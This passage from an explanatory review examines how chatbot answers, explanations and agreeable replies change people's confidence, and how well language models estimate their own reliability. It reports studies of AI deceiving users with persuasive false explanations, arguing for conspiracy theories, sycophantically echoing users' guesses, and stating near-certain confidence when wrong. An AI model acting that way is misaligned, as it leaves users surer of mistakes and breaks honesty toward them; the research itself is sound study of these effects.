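This suggests a less worrying reason for some of the extra confidence. Someone who thinks of 10 cents and then sees the chatbot give the same answer has what looks like independent support. In the experiment on perceptual judgments, people were also much more confident in answers that matched an adviser's.

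Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps distinguish surrender from ordinary trust. If people followed the chatbot because they thought it was accurate, they should have stopped once they learned its advice had been wrong. Many became more selective, but they still followed 58% of the wrong advice.

However, seven puzzles give people few chances to learn how often a chatbot fails, especially if they consult it on only some of them. Someone who can't solve a puzzle may also reasonably prefer a chatbot that is right half the time to a blind guess. So people who kept following the chatbot may not have stopped thinking.

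Marcoccia and colleagues suggest instead that reading a fluent reply lowers people's threshold for answering, meaning how sure they need to be before they give an answer of their own. But people would also stop saying "I don't know" if their confidence rose and their threshold stayed the same.

Suppose a woman answers whenever she is at least 20% sure. Without the AI, she is 10% sure of the turtle's colour and declines. When the chatbot tells her that it is yellow, she becomes 75% sure and answers, with her threshold still at 20%. The large rise in confidence in Study 2 fits this account well and could explain the fall in refusals without any change in the threshold.

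If the AI lowers people's threshold for answering, equally confident people will answer more often with it than without it. For example, people who are 15% sure might usually decline without the AI but usually answer with it. Marcoccia and colleagues report average confidence for each group, which can't show this difference. This comparison might also be difficult with their data, since people with the AI declined only 1% to 2% of the questions in Study 2.

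Trust in the AI may explain much of the rise in confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain their results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know the advice was usually wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has reason to be fairly sure of its answer, and whether that expectation is justified depends on how reliable chatbots usually are.

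Participants' guesses in the study by Fernandes and colleagues also suggest that they trusted ChatGPT too much. They thought it would get 17.7 of the 20 questions right on its own, four more than it did. That is enough to explain why they overestimated their own scores, since they mostly relied on its answers. The researchers say in the HIIT release that people usually asked it only once per question. Before they began, participants expected to score 16.0 with its help, and afterwards they believed they had scored 16.5, so using it did almost nothing to correct their expectations.

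If this is right, people who seem overconfident in themselves are largely overconfident in the chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate trust in the AI from two other possibilities: that having an answer makes committing to one feel easier, and that fluent text suppresses the doubt that would otherwise make people pause. An experiment could separate trust from fluency by giving everyone the same wrong answers while varying how well they are written and how often participants are told that the AI is right.

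## Do explanations make users better judges or only surer ones?

A user who can't tell whether to trust an AI's answer may still be able to judge its reasons. If a chatbot says that the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1, a careful reader can work out that the bat costs only 90 cents more than the ball. Explanations could expose mistakes this way, but Shaw and Nave's participants usually adopted the chatbot's wrong answers even though each came with a short explanation.

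Explanations succeed if they reduce overreliance without making users reject good advice too. Overreliance means following wrong advice that one could have rejected. Users' confidence should rise when the AI is right and fall when it is wrong. If it rises equally in both cases, the explanation hasn't helped them distinguish good advice from bad.

### What the answer adds and what the explanation adds

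In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students answered each puzzle alone, could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or, when the AI's answer came from an image-processing model, a heatmap of the areas that had influenced that answer.

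| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy without making them more confident. The explanation made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy or help them spot the AI's mistakes. In the 206 trials the researchers analysed for this, students were right 33.7% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%.

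The rise in confidence was small, and no group gave a third rating without seeing an explanation, so reconsidering the puzzle may have contributed to the rise. Over the whole consultation, accuracy rose by almost 12 points, while confidence rose by 0.15, or about 4% of the scale's range. The students may well have ended up less overconfident than they began, even if the explanation itself added unwarranted confidence.

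In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people in the United States judged whether short news extracts leaned left, right or neither. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then saw GPT-4o's label with a one-sentence or three-point explanation, and answered again. The researchers used the website AllSides' rating of each publisher's political leaning as the reference label, and GPT-4o's labels matched it about half the time.

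Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, and the increase was about the same when GPT-4o matched the reference label (0.46) as when it didn't (0.45). Wang and colleagues write that participants' agreement with the reference labels went from 47% to about 50%, but their counts show no net change. Participants switched to the reference label in 19 cases and away from it in 19 others, and most switches in each direction followed GPT-4o.

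These labels are a weaker standard than the answer to a puzzle, because an extract from a left-leaning newspaper needn't lean left itself. Two trained researchers who labelled the same articles matched the reference labels only 90% and 82% of the time. The experiment also had no group that saw GPT-4o's label without an explanation. Participants had already chosen the same label as GPT-4o 61% of the time, so the label alone may have reassured many of them.

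The style of the advice might matter as well as its content. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 factual claims were true and let them ask for advice. The advice came in eight styles. One gave the relevant evidence directly, one reasoned from it step by step, and one mostly asked questions. Others added distractions or absurdities, or left out the key fact. On average, accuracy rose from 56% to 72% after advice, and confidence rose with every style.

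For three of the styles, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, and Sabouri and colleagues conclude that advice can make users more certain without improving their judgment. But two of those gains came close to significance, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the distracting style (p = .088), and it also rose with a style that suggested rival interpretations (p = .064). Only the questioning style showed no sign of helping (p = .57).

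Each style also had its own five claims, so differences between the claims may explain some of the results. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, any advice that made people more suspicious would have raised their scores. This may be why people did better even after absurd advice, such as advice that called the noble gases "generous", although that advice also contained the correct facts.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

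Explanations can improve some answers and worsen others while average accuracy stays the same. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Every group that had the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and an argument of one or two sentences for the logic questions.

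Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. For beer reviews, it was 89% without them and 88% with highlights supporting the AI's answer. But such explanations tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and, for beer reviews and logic questions, to reduce it when the AI was wrong. They seem to have made people more willing to accept the AI's advice in general.

Bansal and colleagues analysed participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Of those shown explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% said they used them to skim the text faster. The study measured whether people accepted the AI's advice, not how sure they felt.

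*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring confidence. Its 589 participants rated headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), before and after an AI called each one true or false. The AI was wrong about half the time, and for half the participants it added an explanation written by GPT-3.

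When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. When it called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The ratings combine people's answers with their certainty, so these averages don't show how many people changed their minds and how many became surer of a mistake they had already made.

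False explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, but this could be because ratings had more room to move in the false direction, not because falsehoods are more persuasive. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a false one.

People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected from false explanations. People who said they knew more about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after a false explanation.

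The researchers chose explanations that were easy to mistake for good ones, and even experts may have found them hard to check. A preprint of the study (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) also covers trivia, and one of its examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The "honest" explanation is that the box has matte black paint. Flight recorders are actually bright orange, the color given in the "deceptive" explanation.

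Longer arguments can mislead people too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM instructed to argue for or against it. The LLM could persuade people in either direction, but telling it to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory. Much of its power to promote the theory therefore probably came from false claims, which people could in principle have looked up.

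### Do people respond to the reasons or to the writing?

Fluent writing may make an explanation convincing regardless of the reasons it gives. None of these experiments varied an explanation's fluency while keeping its content the same, but some of their results are relevant.

Danry and colleagues found no significant difference between their honest and false explanations in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so easier reading is unlikely to explain why the false ones changed beliefs more. Participants also responded to the quality of the argument. When explanations supported false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower if the explanation didn't logically support the AI's verdict than if it did.

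In the news experiment, the three-point explanations scored slightly better for readability than the one-sentence ones. People changed 20% of their judgments after seeing a three-point explanation and 8% after a one-sentence one, but their confidence rose by about the same amount in both cases. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. That may not be an effect of fluency, since a longer explanation may also seem to contain more evidence.

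How much people like an explanation style doesn't reliably predict how much it helps them. Sabouri and colleagues' participants liked the distracting style best, and one called it "quick and uncomplicated", but other styles produced clearer gains in accuracy. A company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings could end up with explanations that people enjoy rather than ones that improve their judgment.

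### Chatbots that agree with the user

Training on people's ratings may also make chatbots too agreeable, a tendency known as sycophancy. An agreeable chatbot can make people overconfident without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain this with Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a belief in the light of evidence:

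New belief in a hypothesis ∝ earlier belief × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

Suppose a woman is trying to find a hidden rule for sets of three numbers and knows that 2-4-6 fits it. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" or "any even numbers". Suppose also that 10 sets fit the first rule and 100 fit the second, including those 10. If someone picks 8-10-12 at random from the sets that fit the true rule, that choice is ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. Her belief in the first rule should rise from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after another such example.

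But she might tell a chatbot that she suspects the first rule, and it might pick examples to match her guess. It would then give her sets like 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, so her belief should stay at 50%. If she assumes the examples are random, she will become almost certain of her guess, even though she has reasoned correctly from what she was told. Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis stays where it started, while each user becomes surer of her own first guess.

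One experiment involved 557 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
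| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To match the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only about 5 points. The larger problem is that its users stayed confident in wrong guesses that random examples would have led many of them to doubt. More people left the random group before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose examples matched their guess), but this is unlikely to explain the 62-point difference between that group and the ordinary chatbot's users. Praise was not the main cause. In a fifth group, which used a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% of people found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot.

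Sycophancy may also affect how people see themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Batista and Griffiths report that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' warning about "echo chambers."

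Political opinions usually can't be scored as right or wrong, so greater certainty about them isn't necessarily overconfidence. The higher self-ratings are stronger evidence of overconfidence, because a short chat about politics gives people little reason to raise their opinion of their own intelligence.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the 2025 preprint, participants considered personal conflicts in which most outside observers would have thought them wrong. Those who got agreeable replies rated themselves as more in the right than those whose AI sided with the majority. This comparison can't show how much of the difference came from agreeable replies raising people's confidence and how much from critical replies lowering it.

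### When explanations helped people catch mistakes

Cohen and colleagues found much better results for explanations in another of their experiments. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the law school entrance test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Each student was in one of four groups:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
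|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Students who saw them were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. These students still missed more than half of its mistakes, and the experiment didn't measure whether they felt less sure about the answers they got wrong.

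The same approach did not work for visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, but adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Students who saw Claude's explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

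One likely reason, suggested by Cohen and colleagues, is that explanations of logic questions are easier to check. A student can compare each step of an argument with the written question, but to check an explanation that describes shapes, the student has to translate the description back into a picture. However, Cohen and colleagues note that the two experiments also used different models and explanations.

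But being able to check an argument is not enough. Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of logic questions and found that explanations made people worse at catching mistakes. The results may differ because of the quality of the wrong explanations. One of Bansal's team wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option, in the same style as the arguments for the right ones. ChatGPT-5 was arguing for its own wrong answers, and its arguments may have had gaps that students could see. Cohen and colleagues' "expert" explanations came from Bansal's team, and they helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. This explanation is tentative because the experiment had only four wrong answers.

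Explanations also help more when people could have found the right answer themselves. In Bansal and colleagues' book-review task, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those same reviews correctly, so users had grounds to doubt the AI before considering its reasons.

Some designs encourage people to think before they accept an answer. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy food choices in which people had limited access to the AI's recommendations and had to reason for themselves. This reduced overreliance, but people found it more demanding. In another experiment, people were better at recognising logically flawed statements when an AI turned its reasons into questions than when an AI that was always correct gave them explanations.

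Sabouri and colleagues' questioning style had no such benefit, perhaps because people often lacked the facts to answer. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, the advice was a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected. That question would be little help to someone who didn't know that Knight had co-founded Nike, whereas a person can find a flaw in an argument by rereading it.

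## When is the extra confidence justified?

Someone who consults a reliable adviser ought to become more confident. Even Shaw and Nave, who warn of "cognitive surrender", write that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice. How much confidence a person should gain depends on how often the adviser is right and whether it reaches its answers independently of the person's own.

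### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds, so that 70% becomes 7 to 3:

New odds of being right = old odds × (chance the adviser agrees if she is right ÷ chance it agrees if she is wrong)

Suppose a woman is 70% sure which of two answers is correct, and an adviser that is right 80% of the time picks the same answer without knowing her choice. The adviser would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 20% of the time if she were wrong, so its agreement multiplies her odds of being right by four, from 7:3 to 28:3. She should now be about 90% sure. If the adviser picks the other answer, her odds fall to 7:12, and she should switch to that answer and be about 63% sure of it.

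The adviser will agree with her 62% of the time. Her confidence in her final answer should rise from 70% to 80% on average, matching how often she will be right. It can therefore jump by 20 points when the adviser agrees and still match her accuracy on average, as long as she becomes less sure when the adviser disagrees.

She should gain much less confidence from agreement if the adviser tends to repeat what she has told it. Suppose half its replies repeat her answer and the other half are as independent as before. It then agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. Agreement multiplies her odds of being right by only 1.5, so she should be 78% sure instead of 90%. If every reply repeats her answer, she should stay 70% sure. Disagreement should still lower her confidence as much as before, because the adviser disagrees only when it answers independently.

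A user who doesn't know that the chatbot is echoing her will still become 90% confident. Batista and Griffiths and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) both model rational users who are misled in this way. Batista and Griffiths also cite tests in which seven families of real models went along with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average. A chatbot can't echo a user's answer if she hasn't told it what she thinks.

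Agreement is also weaker evidence when the adviser and the user tend to make the same mistakes. On a question with many possible answers, two independent people seldom choose the same wrong one, so their agreement is usually strong evidence that they are right. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, however, the chatbot's wrong answers were always the tempting ones. For a user deciding between the correct answer and the tempting one, a chatbot that was right half the time was no better than a coin toss. Its agreement should not have raised her confidence, but she had no way of knowing that.

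### How reliable the chatbot would have to be

In Shaw and Nave's first study, access to the chatbot raised confidence by 11.7 points, to 77.0, and the results allow an estimate of how reliable a chatbot would have to be to justify that rise. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. The accuracy figures from that study (45.8% without the chatbot, 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong) give:

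Change in accuracy = 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) − 45.8 = 39.5p − 14.3

Accuracy rises by 11.7 points when p is about 0.66. The table is based on the assumption that the chatbot's reliability would not affect how confident people are or how often they use it.

| Chatbot right | Users' accuracy | Overconfidence | Confidence inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 26 | 6 |
| 66% | 57.5% | 19.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 67% | 10 | −10 |
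| 100% | 71% | 6 | −13.5 |

With a chatbot that is 66% reliable, people would be overconfident by 19.5 points, the same as without it. A more reliable chatbot would make them less overconfident than people working alone. For the third study, where confidence rose by only 4.7 points, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 54%.

The assumption about confidence roughly fits the data, but it could be wrong. If confidence really fell by 1.1 points for each additional puzzle the chatbot got wrong, as estimated, a better chatbot would make people somewhat more confident, and the break-even point in the first study would rise from 66% to 70%. With the steepest decline within the 95% confidence interval, it would rise to 82%.

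The assumption about use is weaker. Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles, but people who had found a chatbot reliable for months would probably consult it more often. If the chatbot was always right, and they consulted it on every puzzle and gave its answer 93% of the time, as participants did when they asked, their accuracy would be about 93%, and a confidence of 77 would be too low.

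### Are today's chatbots that reliable?

Few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, as Shaw and Nave's was. The model that gave advice about films in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was also much weaker on those questions than the chatbots many people use. In July 2026, the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each got five right by the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Claude got three, or four counting its reply that the figurehead on the pirates' ship in *Asterix* changes from album to album.

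That makes at least 13 acceptable replies out of 18, or 72%, compared with one or two out of 18 for the model in the experiments. If participants with no money at stake had copied replies like these and still been 76% sure of their answers, they would have been overconfident by about 4 points instead of 66. Six questions with one reply each from three models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers had picked the questions to be difficult. They also note that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right makes people just as reluctant to say "I don't know."

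*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and the researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

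A single error in 16 tries fails the whole family, so the 86% doesn't mean that 14% of the answers were wrong. If a model that was right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would pass only about 60% of the families, so the mistakes must have been concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and four tries at each question would have produced at least one right answer for only 97.9% of questions. When it was wrong, asking again almost never helped, and a user who saw the same wrong answer twice might well become more confident in it.

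None of these figures measures how reliable chatbots are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had defeated at least one earlier model, so ordinary questions may well be easier. But they wrote their questions clearly and completely, which users often don't do. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversations with participants than when it received the full description. A user's confidence is justified only if it matches how often the advice is right in conversations like hers, and that may be much less often than on a benchmark.

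### When the average hides the mistakes

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and a man copies every answer and feels 95% sure each time. He is perfectly calibrated, and if he used to be right half the time, the chatbot has nearly doubled his accuracy. But he still gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and because he is equally sure of every answer, his confidence can't help him find the mistakes. This hardly matters for film trivia, but it matters a great deal if one of the mistakes concerns a drug dose.

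People in Shaw and Nave's third study were also about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. If a chatbot were right on 95% of the puzzles, people like these would be about 10 points overconfident overall, but still about 45 points overconfident on the puzzles it got wrong.

When an AI is usually right, people can also seem better at judging its advice than they are. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People followed the advice more often with some presentations than with others, but they were no better at distinguishing good advice from bad. Those who followed it more often made more correct decisions simply because most of the advice was correct.

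People's sense of which questions are easy may not help them find the mistakes either. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, people did best on questions about pictures, where the models did worst. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Misreading an image accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element about 40% of the time. Such mistakes are hard to notice without redoing the task.

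When they answered incorrectly, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so even the hedging from Anthropic's models may not help a user tell wrong answers from right ones.

### When people trust advice too little

People can also gain too little confidence from good advice. Researchers measure this with the weight on advice, the share of the distance towards the adviser's answer that a person moves. For multiple-choice questions, it can be written as:

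Weight on advice = (new confidence in the advised answer − old confidence) ÷ (100 − old confidence)

If someone gives the adviser's answer a 40% chance before hearing the advice and a 70% chance afterwards, they have moved 30 of a possible 60 points, so they gave the advice a weight of 50%. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review by Bonaccio and Dalal, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, even when they would do better to move further.

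Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, found much the same with an early LLM. 118 Berkeley students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 subjects, saw an answer from GPT-3.5, and revised their confidence in each option. Students gave the advice an average weight of 36.7%, but a weight of 61.0% would have produced the best combined score for accuracy and calibration. When students still gave the AI's answer a 10% or lower chance of being right after seeing it, it was right 42.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 29% to 56%).

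The students' inconsistent use of the advice hurt their scores more than the low average weight they gave it. Had they applied their own average weight of 36.7% to every question, they would have scored much better, and raising that weight to 61.0% would have added a smaller improvement. Zhang found that they often ignored the advice entirely or trusted it too much. They also misjudged what the AI was good at, overestimating it in elementary mathematics and underestimating it in ten other subjects. Even so, the advice improved their calibration, reducing the expected calibration error of their answers from 18 points to 14.

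More recent users may give AI more weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts and could revise them after seeing advice. They put an estimated weight of 65% on a company's AI, and 55% each on a personal AI and a human expert. These estimates are imprecise, and a different method gave 41% for the personal AI and 44% for the expert. On average, people's final forecasts were more accurate than their initial ones.

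Professionals can make both kinds of mistake at once. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. Accuracy was measured against the combined judgment of five experienced specialists. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, but they raised it when the AI was very confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain.

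Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading and treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. A shadow that misleads the radiologist may mislead the AI too, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the researchers' model, radiologists who only gave the AI too little weight would still have gained something from it, but treating the two readings as independent could make their judgment worse than it would have been without the AI. Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases are best left either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

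Radiologists have expert opinions of their own to defend, while most of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had little idea what colour the turtle was. This may partly explain why the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and Marcoccia's participants copied it. Zhang's students also gave the advice about 6 points more weight in subjects they felt uncomfortable with than in those they felt comfortable with. But even Shaw and Nave's participants got 29% of the puzzles wrong when a correct answer was available, mostly because they hadn't asked for it.

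## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A chatbot could help users find its mistakes by marking the answers most likely to be wrong. To do so, it would need to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and those estimates would have to be lower for its mistakes than for its correct answers.

### Three ways to estimate a model's confidence

An LLM writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra and (C) Melbourne. If the model gives the token "B" a probability of 70%, researchers can take 70% as its confidence in Canberra. This method works best with lettered options, because in free text the probability of one answer can be split between different wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know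 What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which mean the same person. Many companies also don't let outsiders see these probabilities.

Anyone can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree. If a researcher asks for the capital of Australia ten times and seven replies name Canberra, the estimated confidence in that answer is 70%. A person or, often, another LLM has to decide which replies mean the same thing, and ten replies cost ten times as much as one. This method also misses mistakes that the model makes every time. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, when GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong, it usually repeated the same mistake.

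The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, as in "Canberra, 90%". This is called verbalised confidence. The model generates the number like the rest of its text, so it need not match the probability the model assigns to its answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3, a small model from Meta, medical questions from which they had removed the right answer. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, while the probability it assigned to its chosen option averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from a random pick among four options.

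### Scoring the estimates

Expected calibration error, introduced earlier, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score instead looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = Σ (confidence − outcome)² ÷ number of answers

Confidence runs from 0 to 1 here, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose two models answer the same four questions and each gets the first two right:

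| Outcome | Model A's confidence | Squared error | Model B's confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | | 0.05 |

Model A's answers all fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so its expected calibration error is 0. Model B's answers are split equally between two bins, with gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 between confidence and accuracy, so its error is 0.2. Model A has the lower calibration error, but only Model B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. Model B has the better Brier score because that score combines calibration with discrimination. For the same reason, Anna has a better Brier score than Ben, the other chatbot user in the first section (0.20 against 0.30, where lower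 is better).

A model can't improve its expected Brier score by overstating or understating its confidence. If it is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 and stating 50% gives 0.25 (lower is better). But the score also depends on how many answers are right, so scores are comparable only between models that answered the same questions.

### How training on preferences damaged calibration

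*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the answer probabilities of three early language models, including GPT-2, were poorly calibrated.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic got much better results with models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities were close to their accuracy, and calibration improved with size. For open questions, the researchers showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the estimate that the answer was correct. This worked better when they first showed the model several of its other attempts. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. These predictions rose when the researchers supplied a useful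 document or hint, but they were poorly calibrated on new kinds of question.

These were mostly models that had only learned to predict text. Companies usually train chatbots further by rewarding answers people prefer, which can worsen calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that this training generally made the probabilities a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assigned to its answers less accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

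Tian and colleagues explain that this training encourages a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer rather than match how often each answer is right. A model that gave Canberra 70% and Sydney 30% might end up giving Canberra 95%. Some of the information survives, though. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of their preference-trained models with a "temperature" adjustment, which flattens all the probabilities by the same rule. For example, taking the square roots of 95% and 5% and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 81% and 19%.

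Tian and colleagues also found that asking a model to state its confidence as a number often worked better than using its probabilities, which they estimated from the agreement among ten repeated answers. With stated confidence, GPT-4's calibration error fell from 0.078 to 0.024 on trivia and from 0.445 to 0.350 on questions about common misconceptions. Asking for four possible answers, with a probability for each, reduced the error on the misconception questions further, to 0.198.

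Other models give the opposite result. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, while their answer probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites a clinical study in which agreement made this distinction moderately well (AUC 0.68 to 0.79), while stated confidence was consistently too high. Finding the best method therefore requires testing each model.

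### Do chatbots learn from doing a task?

People can revise their confidence after finding a task harder than they expected. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots do the same. Bittel describes the study for Carnegie Mellon University in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. The researchers asked people and four LLMs to answer trivia questions, predict the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and play a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated their scores before and after the tasks.

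People and chatbots both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterward. Cash gives the example of someone who expects to get 18 right, gets 15, and then guesses 16. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. On average, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did.

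Gemini's result is an extreme case, and the chatbots' calibration varied between tasks. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, an earlier poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), reports that ChatGPT was well calibrated when predicting football games, while people were slightly underconfident. But neither people's confidence nor the chatbots' helped much in telling which predictions would be right. The rank correlations between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, where 1 would be perfect.

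The researchers collected the data over two years, using successive versions of the chatbots, so the results come from models that companies have since replaced. An estimate of a total score also doesn't show whether a chatbot could have identified which individual answers were doubtful.

### Why models guess

A model with a usable estimate of its confidence could decline to answer when the estimate was low. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who asked more than once would have had reason to doubt the dates, but each reply on its own looked like an ordinary answer.

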